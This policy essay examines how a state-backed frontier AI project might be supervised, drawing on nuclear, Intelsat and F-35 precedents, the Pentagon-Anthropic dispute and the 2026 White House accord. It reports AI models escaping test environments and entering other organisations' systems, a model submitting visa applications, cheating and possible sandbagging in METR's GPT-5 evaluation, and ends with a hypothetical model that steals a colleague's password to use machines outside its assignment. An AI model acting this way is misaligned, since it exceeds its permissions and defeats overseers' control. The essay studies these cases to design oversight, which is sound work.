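Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership that gives allies less formal power. He expects the United States to reject any voting system in which it could be outvoted or deadlocked. Under his proposal, the United States would consult its allies and the companies, then decide for itself. Partners could object and, if that failed, withdraw.

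Belfield bases his proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries share the costs and Lockheed Martin leads the production. Partners belong to one of three tiers according to their contributions, and the tier affects how much technology they receive, which subcontracts they can bid for and when they get their aircraft. Belfield notes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He would start with a pilot project that trains one AI model, and add money and members only if it went well. Eventually the partnership might buy most of the best chips, which would push private developers to join even without a ban on their own work.

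Belfield compares the allied project with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to a debate rather than a verdict.

The right to withdraw gives partners limited protection. A partner that left after paying for a training run would lose access to the model, while the United States would keep the data centres, which Belfield proposes to locate on American soil. The leading country can also expel a partner. Turkey made parts for the F-35, but the United States removed it from the programme in 2019 because it had bought Russian air-defence missiles.

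Allies would have the most influence before they joined, while the project still needed their chips, machines, energy and researchers. Belfield suggests they could threaten to build a rival project, but he questions how credible the threat would be. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection, and Britain and France might not be able to replace it. Allies would therefore be wise to settle their rights before handing over anything the United States could not easily replace. Intelsat gave its partners votes that Comsat could not take away. For allies in an AGI project, even a small share of votes with a supermajority rule would be safer than a promise of consultation.

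### Whether partners would spread the technology

The main objection to all these designs is that more partners mean more places from which a spy could steal the technology. Khan is the obvious precedent. Belfield discusses another, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who gave the Soviet Union designs from the Manhattan Project. But several other atomic spies were Americans, as Belfield points out, so excluding foreigners would not have been enough to prevent the spying.

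If nine countries each held a complete copy of a model's weights, and each had a 2% chance a year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 17%. If each country instead held one of nine pieces, and a thief needed six to reconstruct the weights, the risk would be tiny as long as the thefts were independent. They might not be, because the same software flaw could expose several countries at once.

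Belfield proposes keeping the machines in the United States, under American security, and vetting staff strictly. The United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so close cooperation with a few allies is possible. Hadshar and MacAskill would likewise limit full access to a few founding members and offer other members less. They suggest that AI might one day help monitor how members use the models, though they call this far from certain.

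Partners can also share a product without sharing the knowledge behind it. Intelsat's members could use inventions from its satellite contracts royalty-free, but the agreement excluded rocket technology, which was also useful for missiles. Areva got working centrifuges without their designs. Belfield compares access to an AI model with the supply of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Most users would send requests to a model that the project ran, and licensed organisations in partner countries might receive the weights, subject to inspection.

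The comparison with uranium fits the weights less well than it fits the requests. A country that diverts reactor fuel has to enrich it further before it can make a bomb, and inspectors can count what is missing. A stolen copy of a model is ready to use, and inspectors would find nothing missing because the original stays in place. Training methods are even harder to protect because researchers carry them in their heads, as Khan carried his knowledge of suppliers. If every founder could send researchers to the project, it would be difficult to keep those methods from spreading, even if nobody copied the weights.

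A partner government that can only send requests to a model cannot easily tell whether the project has skipped a safety test or trained the model to serve one country. Intelsat's members could inspect Comsat's accounts and demand the information they needed to vote. An AGI partnership could give a few vetted inspectors from each country similar access to training records and test results at the project's site, without letting them take the weights or code home. The United States would still have to trust those inspectors, but they would be far fewer than the subcontractors' employees at Almelo.

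## How a frontier AI project differs from the historical cases

A frontier AI project would differ from the nuclear laboratories, Comsat and Urenco in who owns the equipment, how fast the technology changes, how easily a thief can copy it, how well anyone can measure its dangers, who understands it and who buys it. Each difference makes some lessons from those cases less useful and others more useful.

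### Ownership

When the government replaced the operators of Los Alamos and Sandia, it kept the buildings, the equipment and most of the staff. A frontier AI company owns its models, owns or rents its chips and employs its own researchers. If the government replaced the company, it would keep only what the contract gave it. The threat of replacement, the government's strongest leverage over the laboratories, would therefore be much weaker for any work that only one company could do.

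The government can switch suppliers when several companies can do the work. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, and by September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said about 90% of its classified AI work had moved elsewhere (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Merging the leading companies into a national project, as Aschenbrenner predicted would happen, would remove this option.

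After the USEC affair, GAO advised keeping a written plan for replacing the agent. Such a plan matters more when the agent owns everything, and so does having a separate company employ the workforce, as at AWE.

### Speed

Contracts for federally funded research centres run for up to five years before a review. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate there would be nearly 17 doublings in five years (60 ÷ 3.6). In January, METR (2026) had published slower estimates, which give much smaller totals:

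| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, whole period measured | 196.5 days | 9.3 | About 630-fold |
| January 2026, from 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 14.0 | About 16,000-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 16.7 | About 100,000-fold |

None of these totals is a forecast. The longest doubling time in the table is less than twice the shortest, but the five-year totals differ by a factor of more than 160. The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November. A 100,000-fold increase would raise that to about 1,400 years of full-time work, and testers could not time a person on a task that long.

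The trend also mostly describes work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

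On this trend, the time horizon would grow about tenfold even in the one year between NNSA writing an evaluation plan and grading the operator. A plan written for models that could do a day's work would then apply to models that could do two weeks' work.

This counts against supervising an AI project through detailed rules and fixed yearly targets, and even more against anything as slow as Comsat's 12-year rate case. It favours methods that depend on people already there, such as the Safety Board's resident inspectors and the frequent outside reviews at the Office of Science.

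### Copying

Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs in 1975, but Pakistan then spent years finding suppliers, building plants and enriching uranium before it had a weapon. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run them.

Punishing an operator after a theft is less useful than it was at the laboratories, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen file. Better inventories also help less, since copying a file leaves nothing missing. Keeping fewer copies, as Los Alamos did with its disks after 2004, would still help, as would the realistic surprise tests that Y-12 lacked.

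The ability to copy model weights could also help the government. A contract could require the company to deposit a copy of its weights in secure storage, so that officials could keep using the model if the relationship ended. The government could not have kept a duplicate set of Comsat's satellites. But the stored model would soon be out of date, the government would need engineers to run it, and the extra copy would give spies another target.

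### Measurement

When a drum burst in the New Mexico repository in 2014, anyone with the right instrument could detect the plutonium. No such instrument exists for unsafe behaviour in an AI model, so inspectors have to test the model, and their tests may not reveal the problem.

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 10,000. Inspectors who tried 1,000 conversations would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public then had ten million conversations with the model, it would give dangerous help in about 1,000 of them.

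That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had to consider whether the model was strategically performing below its ability in a way that would mislead the testers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that this was unlikely, but also found many cases of cheating. Tests also become less useful as models improve. By January 2026, METR had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do.

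An award fee tied to measured safety would be even less reliable for an AI company than it was at Los Alamos, because the company could earn a full score while its model still had a serious fault.

Some nuclear risks could not be measured directly either, such as the chance that a technician at Pantex would fall onto a weapon. The Safety Board wanted protection against such a fall however rare it was supposed to be. That approach suits AI well, because estimates of rare misbehaviour are likely to be at least as unreliable. AI inspectors also have an advantage over nuclear inspectors, because they can run thousands of tests on a copy of a model without stopping anyone's work.

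### Expertise

Without a company's help, officials can buy access to a model once it is on sale and test what it does. They can also estimate the company's computing power from its data centres and electricity use, but they cannot see its unreleased models, training data or unpublished test results.

Even specialists depend heavily on the companies. METR had far more access than most outsiders get when it examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR became more confident in its results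 partly because of OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Using such a checklist is sensible, but it has the same weakness as the contractor assurance systems at the nuclear sites.

The Department of Energy can ask one weapons laboratory to review another's work because it owns them all. But the engineers best able to judge Anthropic's methods work for OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has good reason not to share its methods with competitors. The old rule that an agency must have the expertise to review a research centre before setting one up is therefore more important for AI and harder to follow. An agency that cannot tell a good safety test from a bad one will also struggle to judge a company by its results, as most reformers of the laboratories wanted agencies to do.

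### Markets

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the US government has a great deal of control over companies such as Lockheed Martin, usually without owning any of their shares. This is partly because it is their main customer, and only governments buy warheads. It also decides who gets a security clearance, stations its own employees in the companies' factories and can make the companies fill its orders first.

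Most of these tools would work on an AI company, but the government's buying power would not. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Even if paid in one year, that would have been less than half a percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. Restrictions on Anthropic's other customers could matter far more than the contract.

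Private customers also provide information, because they find faults in AI systems and complain about them in public. Nuclear warheads had no private customers to do this. An AI project that moved frontier research to a secret site and sold nothing would lose that check, and would be more exposed to the kind of concealment that occurred in the radiation experiments.

Bostrom thinks AI companies may be easier to nationalise than defence companies, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. An AI company employs few people relative to its value, and voters may blame it for job losses.

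### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government was Anthropic's customer, its regulator and its opponent in court. The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

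Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the government, not companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The law already lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

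The Pentagon said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions (Fortune, 2026), but it objected to a supplier setting the limits. Restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). A commander has good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order partway through an operation. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation that was already under way.

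The government went much further than ending the contract, which it could have done instead. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei said officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. He called the two threats contradictory, because the supply-chain designation implied that Claude was dangerous while using the Act implied that it was essential.

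The courts have so far reached opposite results on the two designations:

- **San Francisco, 27 August.** Judge Rita Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing several of its measures, ruling that it had punished Anthropic for protected speech, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
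- **Washington, 25 September.** An appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and not over Anthropic's views on regulating AI. He wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

In her dissent to the Washington ruling, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress meant the law for suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data from it, not for a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels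 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. By early December no decision had become public.

Meanwhile, the government was regulating the company. Constantin reports that the government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend two models, and that Indian developers lost access overnight. A presidential memo that month also barred suppliers from disabling or modifying a model that soldiers depend on unless the government approved.

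At the nuclear laboratories, the government traditionally decides what to do and the contractor decides how. Under that rule, the Pentagon had a strong claim on surveillance, because Congress, the courts and elected officials should decide whether to watch Americans, although a company may still decline to take part. The dispute over autonomous weapons is different because Amodei's main argument was technical. The laboratory directors can raise technical doubts in their yearly letters to the President. Anthropic had no comparable channel, and its customer, the Pentagon, could punish the company for acting on the warning it had given.

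The punishment may also discourage operators of state-backed projects from voicing doubts about a model. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth. If the appeals ruling stands, it strengthens the case for an overseer outside the department that buys the models. A European company that refused a military use would have even less to rely on than Anthropic. It would have to depend on its contract, because the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence.

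### Thierer's case against government control

Policy analyst Adam Thierer sees such disputes as a reason to keep the state out. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships. In his view, both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

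Thierer sees markets as a way to discover what no planner knows in advance. Companies try different ideas, customers reject most of them, and new firms displace old ones. If the government part-owned AI companies, he argues, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Those choices would be political, and he expects them to harm innovation, competitiveness and free speech. He opposes part-ownership even when AI companies propose it, and would instead deal with AI's risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

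The threat to veto U.S. Steel's plans for its Granite City plant fits his warning about political control. The evidence for his prediction about innovation is more mixed, because the partly state-owned Urenco developed far better enrichment technology than USEC did after privatization.

Anthropic's experience partly supports Thierer's argument and partly weakens it. Politics reached the company even though the government owned none of it. But because Anthropic was private, it could refuse the Pentagon's terms, keep selling to other customers and sue. The managers of a state-owned laboratory could have objected, but Hegseth or the President could probably have replaced them the same week.

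### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom wants to make AI companies harder for any government to seize. Under his open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government, presumably the United States, would still regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing an unsafe model. But it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

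Bostrom mainly argues that property rights are old, familiar and well protected, whereas a new international body would take years to build and might break under pressure. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have a personal reason to resist a seizure. Foreign powers could share in the profits of an American company and might feel less need to race against it, though Bostrom does not expect them to give up their own projects as a result. This ownership model could also start immediately, because AI companies already raise money from investors in many countries. Anthropic's recent share offering has moved the industry a little closer to it.

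Bostrom also disputes the idea that a government project would be more democratic. An American national project would exclude the roughly 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American. Even Americans might have little say. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

He backs this with a comparison of Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Share ownership worldwide scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project in which all Americans had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score about 0.96. The gap is small, and the comparison is more about money than control. Bostrom's own illustration includes some shares with one vote each and others with 1,000. If only 1% of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each, their holders would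 cast 91% of the votes. He gives these vote counts only as an example and would like voting rights to be widely spread, but founders may insist on a similar arrangement.

The promises Bostrom wants from the government would not have protected Anthropic. The Pentagon stopped buying from the company and told its contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, but it did not seize or tax the company. Foreign shareholders could likewise keep their shares but lose access to the models, as the Indian developers did. Bostrom accepts that the host country might restrict sales abroad, but argues that foreigners would still be better off with shares than without them.

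Bostrom's model also leaves open the hardest supervisory question, which is how to make a company with private shareholders put its public duty first. The government struggled to do this with USEC. Bostrom describes ownership as half of the picture and leaves most of the rules for AI companies to governments, but he recognises that ordinary rule-making may be too slow. He compares governing rapid AI progress to running a military campaign, in which commanders in the field must use their own judgement, and suggests that officials might need to work inside the company.

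### The case for state direction

Neither a competitive market nor wide shareholding gives an AI company much reason to wait for its rivals. Suppose three companies have each built a model that they cannot yet control reliably, and each needs six months to develop better safeguards. If METR's latest trend continued, the time horizon of the best models would roughly triple in that time. A company that waited alone would fall far behind, and it would do little to protect people because the other two would release their models anyway. All three might prefer to wait together, and a government can order them to do so. Without such an order, no company could be sure that the others would honour an agreement, and competition law might forbid one.

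Bostrom writes that the leading developer may need to slow down at a critical point, and that it has less room to do so when competitors are close behind. If that is the main danger, he suggests that the government could license a single company and suppress or merge the others. His model would then keep its private shareholders, but the state would decide who could build AGI. Thierer's general regulations could also impose a delay, if Congress passed them in time and the regulator understood the models well enough to know when a delay was needed.

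Private control also raises a concern about legitimacy. A company that controlled the most capable AI system might have more military and economic power than most countries, and the public could not vote out its directors. Amodei's limits on surveillance may have been wise, but another chief executive could set worse ones or remove them if offered more money. Elected officials answer to voters for such choices, provided that voters and legislators know about them.

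These are good reasons for the state to have power over the pace and use of frontier AI, but weaker reasons for it to own the companies, since the government suspended two of Anthropic's models without owning any of the company's shares. An order covering only American companies would leave foreign ones free to continue. Officials running a national race to AGI could order a pause, but if they believed China was close behind, they would have much the same reason to avoid one as the three companies do.

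## Structural features for supervising a state-backed AI project

If officials in a race are reluctant to order a pause, it matters who else in the project can stop the work and how soon they learn of a danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers one of the more detailed proposals, based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

### A design for a government-run project

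In her scenario, the US government brings all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. It might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control who gets chips. She takes no position on whether this is likely or wise. She also does not link individual proposals to particular interviews, so the proposals are best read as her own judgments.

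The paper promises four priorities for the project but lists only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to make very capable AI systems behave as intended. It should stay able to abandon the race if it finds that it cannot build AGI safely. And it should plan from the beginning for the period after AGI arrives, when a nuclear-armed rival might feel threatened. She then proposes seven safety features:

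1. Rules on what technical staff must report, with channels for emergencies and dissent.
2. Procedures for pausing the work.
3. A board whose approval the project needs for its riskiest steps.
4. An internal audit team, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe.
5. A body that tracks rivals' progress and plans for international crises.
6. A research project on how to verify that countries are keeping an AI treaty.
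7. A plan for using AI systems to do AI research.

**Reporting.** Staff would report at regular intervals. They would also report whenever a model showed a dangerous capability from a set list or its "effective compute" had grown by a set factor. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy was to test its models at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew eightfold in a year, those policies would require tests about every four, eight and ten months. She would set the reporting thresholds well below the level of danger that would require a pause, so that leaders had some warning.

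She suggests copying CRITIC for emergencies, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President. In its first year, it cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

**Pausing.** Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. One designated person would carry out the halt and would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee who called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the audit and risk teams. If those teams found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision on restarting. The President could also order a halt.

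Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power, letting anyone on the line pull a cord that stops production. In an AI project, a saboteur or a nervous employee could misuse this power. But if 500 people each raised one false alarm every hundred years, the project would have about five a year, and most would stop work for only an hour or so. Sabotage is harder to rule out, so Hastings-Woodhouse also offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. She prefers the stronger version because some dangers might develop too quickly for a review.

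The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before it began training a large model, moved to the next stage of training, used the model internally or gave it wider permissions. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe.

A board that has to approve each step would have much more power than the nuclear Safety Board, which can only advise. When the Safety Board had too few members, it could not make recommendations, but a shortage of members on an approving board would stop the project. With five seats and a two-thirds rule, approval would take four votes, so two vacancies would block every step. A president who wanted the project to continue would have to fill the seats.

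The president could fill the seats with enthusiasts, though, and under the Supreme Court's recent ruling on the Federal Trade Commission he could probably dismiss members who voted no. Congress could require relevant expertise, as it did for the Safety Board, but expertise is harder to define in AI risk than in nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. The pool is small, and AI companies already hire some of these groups to test their models.

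A more basic difficulty with the design, which she acknowledges, is that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's. If the board applied the rules strictly, it would probably have to pause the project until researchers found out how. She thinks the project should accept that delay, but a government that had created the project to beat China might weaken the rules instead.

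**Audit and risk estimates.** Congress could give the project its own inspector general, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers, but few have staff who understand AI. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage but have no say in whether the work continued. In 1983 the National Research Council advised agencies to distinguish measuring a risk from deciding what to do about it, without calling for separate staff. Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate staff because fear of a rival could distort the estimates.

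Under this proposal, the project would also keep the people who assess China's progress apart from those building AGI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that poor assessments of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious. Research on treaties could take place at a national laboratory such as Sandia, with less secrecy so that foreign scientists could help. The project would also limit how much AI systems could speed up its own research. If AI made the research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review each month's work.

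### The White House accord

The government has so far chosen a much lighter approach, and has applied it to private companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text fills one page. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

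| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal safety team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
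| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord creates no legal duties. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the consequences of not complying are also unclear. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start". The accord leaves room for Congress to turn the measures into law later.

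The board committee could be the strongest part of the accord. Directors can question anyone in the company, order managers to fix a fault and replace the chief executive, which no outside evaluator can do. But directors owe loyalty to the company, and the company also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the work some reason to be lenient.

Task force officials trust such audits because of securities law, but that law punishes companies for misleading statements, not for dangerous products. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that has warned investors in terms this broad may have little more to disclose when one of its models behaves badly.

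The accord's wording about unintended access reflects real incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures in testing. Another incident prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

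*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. It told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The visa applications went to a government department, but if a model misbehaved only on its developer's own computers, officials would usually depend on the company to tell them.

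The government's power to respond is also unclear. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review of new models but gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models that same month, presumably under some other power. Companies might be more willing to report a fault if they knew in advance what officials could do about it.

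### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees had access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

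A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

Under the accord, each company can negotiate such terms with its auditor, because the four layers include no right to publish. No federal law requires these arrangements, so a company could presumably end its own, subject to any notice terms in its agreement. The evaluators could also leave and publicly explain why, which gives them some leverage over a company that has advertised their presence.

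Even a narrow right to redact can keep important evidence from the public. Because of Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment, readers had to trust the assessment's conclusions without seeing most of the best evidence. A government overseer with security clearances could read the full version and tell the public whether the redactions hid anything important about safety.

The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only report and persuade. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their methods if each trusts it to keep secrets from the other. However, METR's blind spots could affect both assessments.

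### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

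The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

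These accounts don't establish who is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Basu notes that the dispute came ten days after the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

An ordinary complaints channel would not have settled this kind of dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse favours the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's model, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, must resolve a technical disagreement. The employee can appeal, and in her version a representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. This process protects an employee who disagrees with a manager, but it does not define what employees may show an outsider.

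Congress could make it lawful for a project's employees to give an official overseer any safety information without first asking a manager. The project could still punish them for giving it to a newspaper or a rival. Hastings-Woodhouse would also change the law that protects employees of government contractors. The law now covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether the danger exists. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

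### Eight features and their records

The older cases suggest eight features for a state-backed AI project. Each has at least one case in its favour, but has failed somewhere or carries an obvious risk.

| Feature | Case in its favour | Known failure | Main cost | Closest US arrangement for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate overseer | Outside investigators prosecuted violations at Rocky Flats that the plant's own department had tolerated | Empty seats took away the Safety Board's power to make recommendations | About $45 million a year for the Safety Board | Auditors and evaluators that the companies choose |
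| Guaranteed access | The Safety Board's staff found gaps in accident protection at Pantex | The Department of Energy refused the board eight times in six months of 2026 | Staff time, and more people who know the secrets | METR at Anthropic; four assessors at OpenAI |
| Public reply to findings | Pantex resolved a problem within six years of a formal recommendation, after more than eight years of drift | The energy secretary rejected a recommendation on the Savannah River tritium facilities | Time spent on formal answers | No general duty to reply |
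| Power to stop work | Reviewers found more than 3,400 concerns during the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos | Two classified disks that had never existed helped to trigger that shutdown | $121 million to $370 million, on unreliable estimates | Company managers and boards; unclear government powers |
| Protected dissent | Laboratory directors send the President yearly letters that no official can edit | Los Alamos managers retaliated against employees who reported wrongdoing | Time spent on weak complaints | Company policies, which OpenAI and its former researchers dispute |
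| Fee or licence at risk | The Los Alamos consortium lost most of a year's fee, and later the contract | Regulators would not withdraw USEC's certificate because the country needed its output | A stronger reason to hide faults | No penalty under the accord |
| Cleared legislators | The Joint Committee could demand secret information and control budgets | It became a promoter of the nuclear programme | More people who know the secrets | Ordinary congressional committees |
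| Scheduled renegotiation | Intelsat replaced its interim terms after nine years | A partner with nothing left to offer would have little influence over new terms | Uncertainty for investors and partners | The accord allows for later laws but sets no date |

Funding is the smallest obstacle to a separate overseer, because a body as large as the Safety Board would cost about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. It would be harder to find qualified people and to keep the project from choosing its own inspectors. Congress could help prevent the latter by charging the project a fee and letting the overseer hire the auditors.

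The project would need a much shorter deadline for replying to its overseer than the nuclear weapons program has. At the pace of AI progress METR has measured, a model could be replaced before a year-long plan to fix its fault was complete. Congress could require an answer within a week and bar the project from expanding the model's permissions until the overseer received it. The public could see a summary later.

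Renegotiation could likewise depend on events instead of fixed dates. A nine-year wait like Intelsat's would be far too long, and even a yearly review might come late. The project's charter could require new terms whenever effective compute grows tenfold, or before AI systems take over most of the research. The charter should also specify which terms with foreign partners continue if the talks fail, because otherwise the strongest member could gain by stalling.

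Several of these features are of little use alone. An overseer who can stop work but has no access to the project will rarely know when to stop it. The threat of losing its licence does not deter a company that expects never to get caught, or one that the government cannot do without. Legislators with clearances need someone inside the project who is free to talk to them.

### A hypothetical incident

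In a hypothetical case, a laboratory is using an unreleased model to run experiments on its own computers. The model is not allowed to use other employees' accounts. Three weeks before an important deadline, an engineer reading the logs finds that the model has copied a colleague's password and used it to start work on machines outside its assignment.

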